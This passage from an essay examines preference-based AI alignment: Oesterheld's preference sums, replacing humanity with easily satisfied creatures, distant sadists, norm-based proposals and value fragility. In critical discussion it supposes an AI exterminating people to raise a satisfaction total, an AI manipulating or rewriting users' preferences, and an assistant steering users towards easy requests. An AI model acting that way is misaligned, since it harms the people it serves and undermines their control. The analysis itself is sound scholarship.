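$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

Here $s$ stands for the presence of the structure at a particular time. $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with the goal $u$ would pick this structure, so it is high when the structure serves $u$ well and few others do. $P(u)$ is the plausibility of the goal beforehand, which is higher for simpler goals. To get the value of a whole history $h$ of the universe, Oesterheld adds up every utility function, weighted by its probability, for every structure at every time:

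$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s}\sum_{u} P(u \mid s)\,u(h).$$

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let there be two possible goals: "keep the room at 22.5 °C", with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and "don't care", with the remaining 999. A million different structures would fit in the available space. A chooser who doesn't care picks one at random, but a chooser who wants the room at 22.5 °C picks a thermostat 1% of the time. If we find a thermostat, the probability that its goal is the temperature is

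$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.01}{0.001 \times 0.01 + 0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 91\%.$$

A rock does nothing for the temperature, so neither chooser picks it more than one time in a million, and the probability for the rock is at most 0.1%. Almost all of its share goes to "don't care", which gives every history the same number and so can't affect any decision. Rocks are therefore effectively excluded without anyone having to draw a line between agents and objects.

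However, feelings don't appear in the formulas, so the unfeeling factory counts as much as the conscious Clippy if it is equally well suited to making paperclips. The thermostat's 91% is also far above the tiny weight that Tomasik had in mind. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This is hard to check because the total can't be computed, even in principle. The sum also covers every finite set of cells, so it counts a creature once as a whole and again for each version with one cell missing.

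The definition leaves other choices open too. The prior probabilities are subjective, and $P(s \mid u)$ depends on what a rational chooser would do, which decision theorists dispute. Most importantly, $u$ and $2u$ describe the same preferences, but a structure with $2u$ has twice the influence on the sum. Ann's and Ben's holiday scales raised the same problem. Oesterheld says that his approach makes the problem more explicit without solving it, and then sets it aside.

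### Creatures that are easier to satisfy

An AI that adds up satisfied preferences can raise the total by changing who exists. According to the online essay *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, an AI programmed with preference utilitarianism would exterminate humanity and replace it with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy. Dai's outcome rule already allowed contented newcomers to replace the original people, and there could also be more of them. Suppose the available resources can support either eight billion people with a satisfaction of 70 each, for a total of 560 billion, or eighty billion simpler creatures with 100 each, for a total of 8,000 billion. People strongly prefer not to be killed, but replacing them would still raise the total unless each death subtracted more than 930, about thirteen times the satisfaction of a whole life.

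The essay tries to prevent this by giving priority to creatures with complex, humanlike values. It makes three judgements about which populations to create:

- Humans with a total welfare of 50 are better than animals with a total of 100.
- Humans with 50 alongside animals with −75 are worse than nobody at all.
- Animals with 100 alongside other animals with −75 are better than nobody at all, since the total is 25.

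Each judgement sounds reasonable, but together they form a cycle. If we start with the two groups of animals and replace the happy ones with humans, the change is an improvement according to the first judgement, yet it turns a population that is better than nothing into one that is worse than nothing. A dealer could exploit these preferences as he exploited the stamp collector's. The essay's fix is a rule that a population with negative total welfare can never be better than one with positive total welfare. As a commenter objected, this could make the choice between humans and animals depend on how happy some other animals are in a distant supercluster of galaxies.

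Another commenter thought that giving any value to happy simple creatures would commit us to creating vast numbers of viruses, which are "happy" when they replicate. If we instead ignore all creatures below some threshold, we seem to permit torturing a cat.

The essay's author later noticed that creating someone differs from replacing someone. They would create a person whose life will contain 100 units of welfare rather than one with 95, but would not kill an existing person with 95 still to come to make room for one with 100. Most people would agree. A plain sum of satisfied preferences can't account for this difference, because in such a sum enough new satisfaction will outweigh the death.

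Carlsmith extends the idea to a universe full of tiny agents without consciousness, each of which wants a single bit to be on rather than off. If each agent needed only a thousand bytes, eight one-terabyte drives would hold as many of them as there are people on Earth. He admits that this is far from the fairest picture of preference utilitarianism. Tomasik describes an even easier way to create satisfied preferences, which is to give everyone the additional preference that 2 + 2 = 4.

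### Counting only frustration

To avoid such results, Tomasik distinguishes between valuing the satisfaction of preferences and valuing whatever existing beings prefer. Under the second view, creating a new preference about arithmetic achieves nothing, because nobody wanted it. The philosopher Christoph Fehige calls a similar position antifrustrationism. It holds that we should satisfy the preferences that beings have, but have no obligation "to make satisfied preferrers".

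If a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, only frustrated preferences affect the total. So the agents that want their bits on add nothing to it, and neither do the creatures that replace humanity. But then no universe can score higher than an empty one, which scores zero. As Carlsmith points out, on such a view, nothingness is better than Utopia plus a single papercut.

Minimizing frustrated preferences might not protect the people alive today either. Killing them all might cause 1,000 units of frustration per person, while each of their descendants would have 100 units in an ordinary life. If every generation is the same size, extinction would then cause less frustration than letting humanity continue for more than ten generations. We could avoid this by counting only the preferences of people who already exist, but then ruining the planet for later generations would matter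 only as much as people today care about them.

### Everyone who might exist

One could instead include every possible person in the sum. This is natural enough when parents ask how good a child's life would be before deciding whether to have the child. A hedonist can give everyone who never exists a score of zero, since they feel nothing. But people can have preferences about worlds they don't exist in. Clippy ranks worlds by their paperclips, whether or not she exists in them. If building her would use up steel that could make more paperclips than she ever would, we would satisfy her preferences better by making the paperclips and not building her.

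Clippy is only one of infinitely many possible agents. For every utility function $u$ there is a reversed one, $-u$, and if the two count equally, they add up to zero for every outcome. If every pair cancels, the AI has no reason to do one thing rather than another. If simpler utility functions count for more, as they do in Oesterheld's prior, the pairs may not cancel exactly, because one function may take a few more symbols to write down than its reverse. What remains would then depend partly on the choice of programming language. We could also count an agent's preferences only in worlds where it exists. Then, if we built Clippy, her objection that we hadn't used the steel for paperclips would count.

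niplav considers something closer to present technology. Suppose that a strong wish to have been born is partly genetic, and that we can select embryos for it. If possible people's preferences count, we should apparently enlarge humanity as fast as we can with such people, even though they may enjoy their lives no more than anyone else does. If we push this further, the being with the strongest possible wish to exist may not resemble a person at all. niplav suggests that it might be an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

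Starting from the preferences that exist now isn't enough, because one of them might be a preference $P$ that there be as many instances of $P$ as possible. A preference can refer to itself, just as some computer programs print their own code. If new preferences count as soon as they come into existence, each copy of $P$ adds another vote for more copies. Starting from one copy, 33 doublings produce more copies than there are people, and eventually $P$ fills the universe. The alternative is to count only the preferences that exist on one fixed date, as Dai's frozen rule does.

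### Wanting one's life to go badly

It is at least clear what would satisfy $P$, but some other preferences about preferences lead to contradictions. Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (2009) considers someone whose ordinary desires leave him with a welfare of −6, and who also wants, with an intensity of 10, to have negative welfare. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is positive, so the desire isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is negative, so it is satisfied.

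A defender of preference theories could deny that anyone can have this desire. But a self-loathing man in a bar may insist that he does, and the problem also arises between two people. If Ann wants only that Ben be well off, and Ben wants only that Ann be badly off, there is no consistent way to say how well off either of them is. Skow prefers to let desires be partly satisfied. For example, if a welfare of −1 half-satisfies the man's wish to be badly off, the wish contributes 5 instead of 10. His welfare is then 5 − 6 = −1, and the contradiction disappears.

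In *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, Davies (2023) describes a man who thinks he is better off if no more than nine of his judgements about his own good are satisfied. Exactly nine of his other judgements are satisfied. If this one were satisfied too, the total would be ten, which is more than he thinks is good for him, so it isn't satisfied.

Trouble also comes from people who care too much about others. In a city of saints, each citizen wants only whatever best satisfies the citizens' preferences as a whole. If $U$ is the average of their utility functions and each of them adopts $U$ as her own, the definition reduces to $U = U$, which any utility function satisfies. Now let one of the $n$ citizens be Clippy, with the utility function $c$. Then

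$$U = \frac{(n-1)\,U + c}{n},$$

which simplifies to $U = c$. However many saints there are, the city makes paperclips. The saints have left the decision to the only citizen with a goal of her own.

Carlsmith thinks such puzzles resemble the sentence "This sentence is false" and give little reason to reject preference theories in particular. That seems right for the man in the bar. His wish is a problem only for somebody who defines welfare as the satisfaction of wishes like his, and Skow's repair deals with it. The city of saints is more awkward, because a machine that exists only to satisfy everybody's preferences is itself a saint, so its designers have to leave its own preferences out of the sum.

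### The patch of desert

Carlsmith is willing to satisfy some strange preferences. If a man far away wants the number of tennis balls in a certain box to be even, and will never find out whether it is, Carlsmith would gladly add a ball. He begins to object when such favours require large sacrifices. There might be so many paperclip maximizers in distant star systems that the best way to satisfy preferences overall is to build paperclip factories here rather than save lives, even though the maximizers would never know. Or a machine might produce one AI system after another, each with a randomly chosen ranking of possible worlds. Someone who tried to satisfy them all would in effect devote his life to making the world random.

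Then there are the sadists. Imagine a great many of them scattered across the universe, all of whom want somebody to suffer in one patch of desert that they will never see. If the victim's preference against suffering has strength $v$, and each of $n$ sadists has a preference of strength $s$, the sum favours the suffering when

$$n\,s > v, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > \frac{v}{s}.$$

The sadists can therefore always win if there are enough of them. How many it takes depends on how we compare strengths.

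| How we compare strengths | Victim loses | Each sadist gains | Sadists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By intensity, if the victim's preference is a million times as intense | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| Everyone's scale runs from 0 to 100, and the desert makes up 1% of what each sadist cares about | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Everyone's scale runs from 0 to 100, and the sadists care about nothing else | 100 | 100 | 2 |

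Giving everyone the same scale lets two obsessives outvote a torture victim, even though it looks fair. Tomasik argues against it with a milder case, in which a creature whose only possible lives contain 62 or 63 cookies would have as much at stake as someone who faces either a fulfilling life or days of torture followed by death. He would compare intensities instead, but there is no agreed way to measure them across different minds.

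The calculation also assumes that the victim's preference has finite strength. Some people say they wouldn't accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. If we took that literally, no number of sadists could outweigh such a preference. But then a person who would accept no amount of pleasure in return for an insult to her reputation could also overrule everyone else, so Tomasik treats such preferences as extremely strong but finite.

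Harsanyi suggests that a practical way to judge the strength of a preference is by how much a person will risk for it. Someone who risked his life to escape from a despotic government and get a university education must want that education very much, and helping him should have high priority. But a sadist might also risk his life for the desert. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon denied that the strength of a preference establishes its priority. In his example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument is still weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat.

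### Who decides what to leave out

Harsanyi excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, when summing preferences, even if they would survive full information and careful thought. He argues that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of malice. He excludes only the hostile part of the sadist's personality from the moral community, and the sadist himself remains a member.

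Carlsmith asks who decided to leave out the sadists. Preference utilitarianism was attractive because it would stop helpers from imposing their own will, and a helper who excludes the sadists has imposed hers. He adds that the sum of preferences alone doesn't distinguish the sadists from a crowd of paperclip maximizers who want the same desert covered in paperclips, against the wishes of one conservationist who wants it to stay sand. Most people would find the suffering worse even if the numbers were identical.

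Harsanyi can answer part of this, because his principle of preference autonomy is about how to decide what is good for a person. He can grant that suffering in the desert would be good for the sadist and still deny that anybody should provide it. Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* likewise defends the view that getting what one wants makes one's life go better, even when the desire is base or pointless. One can accept this claim about individual lives without adding all those lives together. But a machine needs a rule for what to leave out of the total. Harsanyi admitted that he had no general theory of which interests are legitimate, and said that finding one would be a major step forward.

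Excluding malice doesn't deal with the distant paperclip maximizers either, because they wish nobody harm. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi widened the exclusion to all "external" preferences, including those about remote parts of the universe. Philosophers generally use the term for preferences about other people's lives rather than one's own. The wider rule removes both the sadists' and the maximizers' preferences without anyone having to judge their motives. It also removes Bob's wishes for his sister to be well and for a utopia he will never see, so a helper who follows it sends Bob on the cruise after all.

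Another reply is that sadistic preferences would disappear if people knew more and thought more clearly. Tomasik expects this of most perverse preferences. For the rest, he suggests looking at the parts of the mind that produce them. In his example, a pig wants to be tortured because a signal from the emotional part of its brain gets reversed on the way to the part that controls its behaviour. If we count the original signal, we should stop the torture. This is a good answer for the pig, but it doesn't help with a sadist who has no such internal conflict, and Carlsmith's cases can include enough of these sadists for the problem to remain.

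Carlsmith concludes that some imposition is the lesser evil. He compares the altruist to Johnny Appleseed, the American nurseryman famous for planting apple trees wherever he went. The altruist offers others her own idea of a good life, as Appleseed offered apple trees, even though some farmers would have preferred cherries. Most humans want roughly what she is offering. She shouldn't force it on those who don't, but she may spend more of her effort on those who do.

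Carlsmith still strongly favours helping others on their own terms. If a grandmother wants to give little Billy a guide to wildflowers and he wants an Xbox, she should lean heavily towards the Xbox. Even agents with very different goals can gain from peace and trade, so people have reasons to consider what Clippy wants without wanting it themselves. But Carlsmith doesn't think such cooperation can replace altruism, because it wrongly leaves out those with no power, such as a mouse shivering in the cold with nothing to trade.

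## The case for aiming at norms, roles and reasons instead of preferences

Carlsmith still usually takes other people's preferences as his guide, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects preferences as the target altogether. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard them as evidence of what people value, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a patient's health. An AI that aimed only to satisfy preferences could therefore succeed without serving what people value, just as a nurse could get a normal reading by dipping the thermometer in lukewarm water.

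"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" divides the preferentist approach into four theses. The first is that people act, at least approximately, to satisfy their preferences. The second is that rational agents must do so. The third is that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that an AI serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together. One can reject some of these theses and keep the others, but most alignment methods assume at least two.

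### What a ranking leaves out

Many AI researchers treat human mistakes as random, as in the off-switch game, but real mistakes follow patterns, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Someone who takes the same route to work every day may be saving herself the trouble of planning. This assumption also counts against the theory that Alice wants to lose at poker and always chooses badly, since always choosing badly would be a strange way to save effort. But assuming that people are fairly sensible is itself one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an observer would need.

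There is also a problem with how researchers represent preferences. A reward function scores each action $a_t$ by the state of the world $s_t$ at the time, and the value of a whole history is the sum

$$\sum_t R(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose Ann promises on Monday to help Ben move house on Friday. Whether she does wrong by staying in bed on Friday depends on that promise, so a score based on a description of Friday can't account for this unless the description includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories can handle promises, but it still gives each history a single number, which requires Ann to be able to compare any two histories.

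Sometimes people can't. In an example from the paper, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option better. This needn't mean that they are equally good. Suppose the second country offers her an extra $100 a year. If the options had been exactly level, this would settle the matter, but she may well remain torn. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would need

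$$u(\text{stay}) = u(\text{move}) \quad\text{and}\quad u(\text{stay}) = u(\text{move} + \$100),$$

although she clearly prefers moving with the money to moving without it. Freedom and security are incomparable values for her, at least in this choice.

She may have a ranking that she hasn't worked out yet, in which case more thought should reveal it. If she has none, an AI that assigns numbers to her options may push her towards one country before she has formed a view.

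Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different model of how people choose. The woman first judges each option by each of her values, such as freedom and security. She then weighs these values against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. On this model, as in *Constructive Alignment*, people construct their preferences, and how they do so matters for predicting what they will want next. Two women may both prefer to stay, one for the sake of political freedom and the other to look after her mother. If both mothers die, only the second woman loses her reason for staying, and a preference ranking doesn't record that reason.

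### Rational agents with gaps

The usual argument that rational agents need a complete ranking also relies on a money pump. Suppose the woman holds a visa for the second country with the extra $100 a year. A dealer offers to swap it for the right to stay where she is. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers to swap that right for the same visa without the money, and again she may accept. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with something she likes less than what she started with.

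*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes its answer from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The person choosing can follow a rule never to accept an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. She has already given up the visa with the money, so she refuses the visa without it and stays. She loses nothing she cares about, and she never has to decide how much freedom is worth.

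This shows that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being open to exploitation, but not that the gaps will make much difference to its behaviour. After the first swap, the woman acts just like someone who ranked staying above both visas from the beginning.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that expected utility theory is little help in predicting what advanced AI will do. Any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximizes some utility function, so predicting danger requires further assumptions about which goals an AI is likely to have.

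They do see a practical use for gaps in an assistant's ranking of outcomes. Suppose an assistant scores 10 for carrying out an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and tries to maximize its total. It then has a reason to talk its user into asking for easy things. If it instead ranks outcomes only within each request and treats outcomes under different requests as incomparable, it no longer has that reason. But how to build such an assistant at scale remains unclear.

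### What a good assistant does

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI can learn and satisfy someone's preferences in a narrow task such as buying groceries, because people usually know how to trade price against quality and a mistake does limited harm. They propose that an assistant that helps someone for years should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, because that person's preferences will change, conflict and fail to cover some choices.

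An assistant guided by the norms of its role doesn't presume to know exactly what its user wants. If she is deciding whether to emigrate, it finds out about wages and visas and helps her think, but it doesn't choose for her. It lets her values develop without manipulating her. If she wants to hurt somebody because she is angry, it may try to dissuade her and may refuse to take part. It still needs to learn her preferences, but it uses them as information for doing its job.

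Other roles have other standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road even when its passenger is late and wants it to speed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this but describe it incorrectly. When developers ask people which of two chatbot answers is more truthful, someone who prefers the flattering answer can still recognize that it is false. Her response is evidence about a standard of truthfulness, although researchers usually call it a preference.

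### From a sum to an agreement

The technical argument for adding up preferences comes from a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that an AI and everyone it serves meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

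Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by asking what someone would choose if she were equally likely to be any of these people.

The theorem doesn't apply to the woman who can't rank her two countries, since she has no utility function $U_i$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds the practical objection that nobody could gather everyone's preferences and compute the best plan for the whole world. It also argues that the developers who might try answer to investors and governments, so an AI that claimed to serve humanity impartially would more likely serve its creators.

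Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want people to agree on standards for each kind of AI system. They call this approach contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that justifies rules by what people could agree to. One example is an AI model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy this ability, but the agreed standards could let the copyright holders veto it.

Suppose a hundred readers would each pay $1 for copies of an author's stories, and the copying would cost her $60. If we add up preferences in dollars, the readers' $100 outweighs the author's $60, so the copying goes ahead and she bears the loss. If she has a veto, the readers can offer her 70 cents each for permission. She then gains $10 overall and each reader gains 30 cents, without anyone having to compare her feelings with theirs.

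But the outcome depends on who has the right to begin with. If readers may copy without permission, the author would have to pay them to stop. She would offer at most $60 and they would want $100, so they copy the stories and she gets nothing. Bargaining can't settle who should have that right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an agreement needs fair conditions, and they lean towards requiring standards that nobody could reasonably reject. They leave open exactly what makes an agreement fair.

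If people don't reach an agreement, an AI could follow the rules they would probably have agreed to. If a disagreement affects nobody else, each side can run its own system. For dangerous systems, the paper expresses hope that people will at least settle on minimum safety standards, which should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

### How common is the preferentist approach?

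The claim that preferences dominate alignment research is partly testable. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. At least two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about its view of values.

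| Finding | Share of papers | How often the readers agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

Another 91% did not say which group of people's values the AI should follow.

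Some of these results are firmer than others. If two people each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers, they would agree about 67% of the time by chance, so the readers' 75% agreement is not much better. The readers agreed only about half the time on whether values can change. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%.

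The sample is also biased towards the conclusion. Papers that cite work on learning from human preferences tend to use human preferences, and the standard method maximizes a learned reward, so a high figure for utility maximization is expected. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this last point. Their review shows that the preferentist approach is normal in one large and influential line of research, but not how common it is in alignment as a whole.

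A method can also be good without a definition of its target, just as engineers can build a good thermometer without a philosophical account of heat. The missing definition matters more when a paper claims that its method captures human values, because nobody can check that claim without one.

### Giving values more structure

If preferences record too little, developers could write values down in words, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think that plain text has its own problems. Suppose developers instruct an AI to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give him the answers to help him pass, refuse to help him learn, or explain the ideas and let him work out the answers. The word "helpful" is too vague to determine which it should do. Members of the public who helped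 draft principles for one AI system proposed that it "should be fun", which is even vaguer.

Edelman and colleagues want what they call thick models of value. Concepts such as "honest" and "cruel" are thick because they describe conduct as well as judging it, whereas "better" is thin because it doesn't specify what makes a thing better. A thick model restricts what can count as a value and records how values support one another. It might exclude "getting rich" if someone wants money only as a means to something else. It might also count a new value as an improvement only if that value corrects an error or omission in the old one, which would help separate moral progress from mere change.

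The "full stack" in the title includes companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. For example, a user of an online platform wants meaningful connection with other people, but the platform measures daily active users, its advertisers count views, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. An AI that perfectly serves the platform's goals may therefore do little for the user.

Their main example of a thick model is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. It begins with a hard case, such as what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. In interviews with an AI system, participants explain what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some who started with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up caring about whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then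 judge whether someone who moved from one such value to another would become wiser. The method combines these judgements into a graph and uses it to find the values the group considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but people can accept a method as fair even if it doesn't find the right values. The method may also get agreement partly because it leaves the hardest question open. People on both sides can want the girl to talk to a mentor, but the chatbot still has to decide what to do if she asks for the address of a clinic. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

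### Flourishing and aspirations

Role standards cover how an AI should behave towards people, while other recent proposals focus more on what it should do for them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology long concentrated on mental illness. They want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as remain safe. They consider preferences a poor guide to flourishing because people may prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to understanding.

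One approach combines pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and good character, on the grounds that these tend to support one another. This avoids taking sides in the old dispute over what makes a life go well, but it doesn't help when the four conflict. Someone who works late every night on a novel may satisfy her strongest desire while harming her health and friendships, and this approach doesn't tell an assistant whether to encourage her.

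Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that such an assistant could become paternalistic, so they propose that users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. One user could authorize an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, while another could choose one that simply follows instructions. This safeguard is reasonable, but it makes the assistant's behavior depend on preferences again. The novelist's preference about what kind of help to have determines whether the assistant overrides her preference for another hour of writing. If addiction or fear shaped her preference about help, letting her choose the assistant won't correct it.

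Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are much less willing to let users or communities decide. They propose a fixed minimum standard for all AI systems, which they call the floor. An AI should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, but only within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Cultures may differ above the floor, for example over individualism or the duties of adult children, but none may fall below it.

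Their reason is that people often hold values that an AI shouldn't spread. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on the same grounds, because people with bad values may simply negotiate standards that endorse those values.

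The objection is good, but it isn't clear that the floor does better. Kazeev and Phan report that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate and honest AI there would have to tell parents about the harm, but if they still asked for advice on punishment, the four requirements don't plainly forbid giving it. Kazeev and Phan allow for separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, but then those limits protect the child instead of the four requirements, and somebody has to choose the limits.

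They defend the floor against the charge of cultural bias by pointing out that each part depends on something other than people's opinions. A factual claim, for example, is true or false whatever the majority thinks. This defense works well for accuracy but less well for competence, because success depends on what one is trying to achieve. They accept that an educational plan could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and leave this choice to the user.

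Kazeev and Phan argue that if developers judge an AI purely by results, it may learn to tell paternalistic lies. For instance, patients who are overconfident about a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so the AI would exaggerate the treatment's chances of success. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a limit that no good result can outweigh.

### When people disagree about the norms

All these proposals assume that people can identify suitable standards. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Those who wanted truth disagreed about what it required. Some asked for sources, others for expert opinion, and some for unpopular views. People also disagreed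 about whether an AI should seem human and how strict its safety limits should be.

The answers were short, about 40 words on average, and came from English-speaking online workers. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted, so the figures don't show that half the respondents are indifferent to it. The different meanings of "truthful" are better evidence of a problem for norms. Almost everyone could vote for a rule that an AI must be truthful and still disagree about whether the AI should repeat the expert consensus.

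Defenders of norms can answer that people already live with vague rules. A doctor's duty of care doesn't list every case, so courts and professional bodies fill in the details. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that many people distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Unlike a comparison between two answers, a standard can express that distinction. But filling in the details takes time and an institution that people trust, and a widely used AI may meet thousands of new cases before a court rules on any of them.

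The more basic reply is that norms don't replace preferences. Asking whether people would accept a rule usually means asking whether they would prefer it to the alternatives. If the agreement is hypothetical, an AI has to predict what they would accept after hearing the reasons, which is very close to learning their idealized preferences. It then still faces the difficulty of choosing which idealization to use.

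Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept much of this, because they never proposed to ignore preferences. But their approach changes how the AI uses preferences. In the copyright example, the author only had to compare how she would fare with and without the deal, whereas adding up everyone's preferences would have meant weighing her loss against the readers' gains. People may also find it easier to agree on a rule against copying without permission than on how much everyone's enjoyment of stories is worth.

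### The altered people and the distant sadists

The norms proposal leads to the right verdict about the two people whom an AI could make perfectly content by altering them. A good assistant doesn't manipulate its users, and rewriting someone's preferences without her consent is clearly manipulation, however satisfied she is afterwards. We can also use this standard to distinguish Bob's swimming lessons from his conspiracy theories.

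It can do this because the word "manipulate" makes a distinction that satisfaction scores couldn't. Nobody has defined the word precisely enough for a machine to apply it in hard cases, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concedes that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. Suppose the AI spends ten years giving the two people sincere, accurate arguments for wanting less, and does so because contented people are easier to serve. People would disagree about whether this was manipulation or legitimate philosophical argument.

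Relying on agreement raises Dai's question about dates again. An AI that follows whatever norms people currently accept could change those norms and then get people's approval. Fixing the norms at one date would prevent this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to adapt as norms evolve, so they need some test for which changes an AI should adapt to.

Their proposal about gaps in an AI's preferences is more exact, but it achieves less. An AI that treats outcomes under different human preferences as incomparable can't rank an outcome that scores 100 by the altered preferences above one that scores 70 by the original ones, so it has no reason to change anyone's preferences. But it also has no reason to avoid changing them, and might do so as a side effect.

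The proposal has an advantage in the case of the distant sadists that doesn't depend on vague words. The sadists won because their small gains added up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, where people seriously disagree about harm, one might give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The number of sadists would then be irrelevant, so a victim who stands to lose 100 would win even against a trillion sadists who each stand to gain 1.

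The rule still requires someone to compare the strength of people's objections. If everyone's scale has the same range, a sadist whose only concern is the desert has as strong an objection as the victim. To break the tie, we have to say that his objection is unreasonable, which is much the same judgement Harsanyi made when he excluded antisocial preferences. Ignoring the number of people affected also causes problems in ordinary cases. The rule would spare one person two broken legs rather than spare a thousand people one broken leg each.

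The victim's protection also depends on the kind of agreement. One of the paper's practical arguments is that largely self-interested parties can all gain from shared norms. But the victim, like Carlsmith's shivering mouse, may have nothing to offer the sadists. A rule that nobody could reasonably reject would protect her whether or not she could bargain. Such a rule might not protect the mouse, which can't give or assess reasons, unless somebody speaks for it.

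Defenders could add that no assistant or self-driving car will ever have to weigh the preferences of distant sadists against those of a victim. The absurd cases arise when a machine pursues one formula without limit, and an AI with a limited role doesn't do that. This is a good reason to prefer limited roles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems under different norms than one machine powerful enough to shape the whole future. But if somebody builds that machine anyway, the standards for a good assistant don't settle what its goal should be, including what it should do with the desert.

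## Does a small error in the goal lose almost everything?

If somebody builds a machine powerful enough to shape the whole future, its goal will probably be at least slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's imagined minds that lack just one human value suggest that a slight error could lose almost everything, but they can't show how often it would. Later writers have tried to define value fragility more precisely, prove it under stated conditions, and find where it doesn't hold.

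### Almost the same values

Carlsmith describes value fragility as the claim that if the values of two agents, A and B, still differ slightly after both have reflected on them, a future optimized very intensely for A's values will, by default, be worth little by B's. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with the case where A is an AI and B is humanity. He thought that if 1,000 bytes exactly specified worthwhile happiness and somebody began to alter them, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

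The claim that value is fragile is different from the claim that people's values diverge when they reflect. Two sisters might disagree about animals and art today but reach the same values after years of thought. Value could then be fragile without giving either sister reason to dread the other's ideal future. If value isn't fragile, they might reach slightly different values and each still be delighted by the other's ideal future. Each has reason to dread it only if their values still differ after reflection and value is fragile. Carlsmith doubts that reflection makes people's values diverge so easily. He expects that, in many cases, slightly different versions of one person would reach the same values.

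Fragility also has clear exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with Clippy's ideal universe, although Clippy would hate a universe with only one. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would not object to a universe of staples or bare rock. And if A cares even a little about how things go by B's standards, A's ideal future may contain much of what B wants. So the claim can't hold for every pair of values, but it might still hold for humans and the AI systems they are likely to build.

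### Why ordinary agreement breaks down

A slightly wrong goal agrees with the right one in most familiar cases, or nobody would mistake it for the right one. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, stealing from the poor is wrong under nearly all moral theories, because people judge the theories by how well they fit such cases. But taken to extremes, one theory implies that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and another that we should sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

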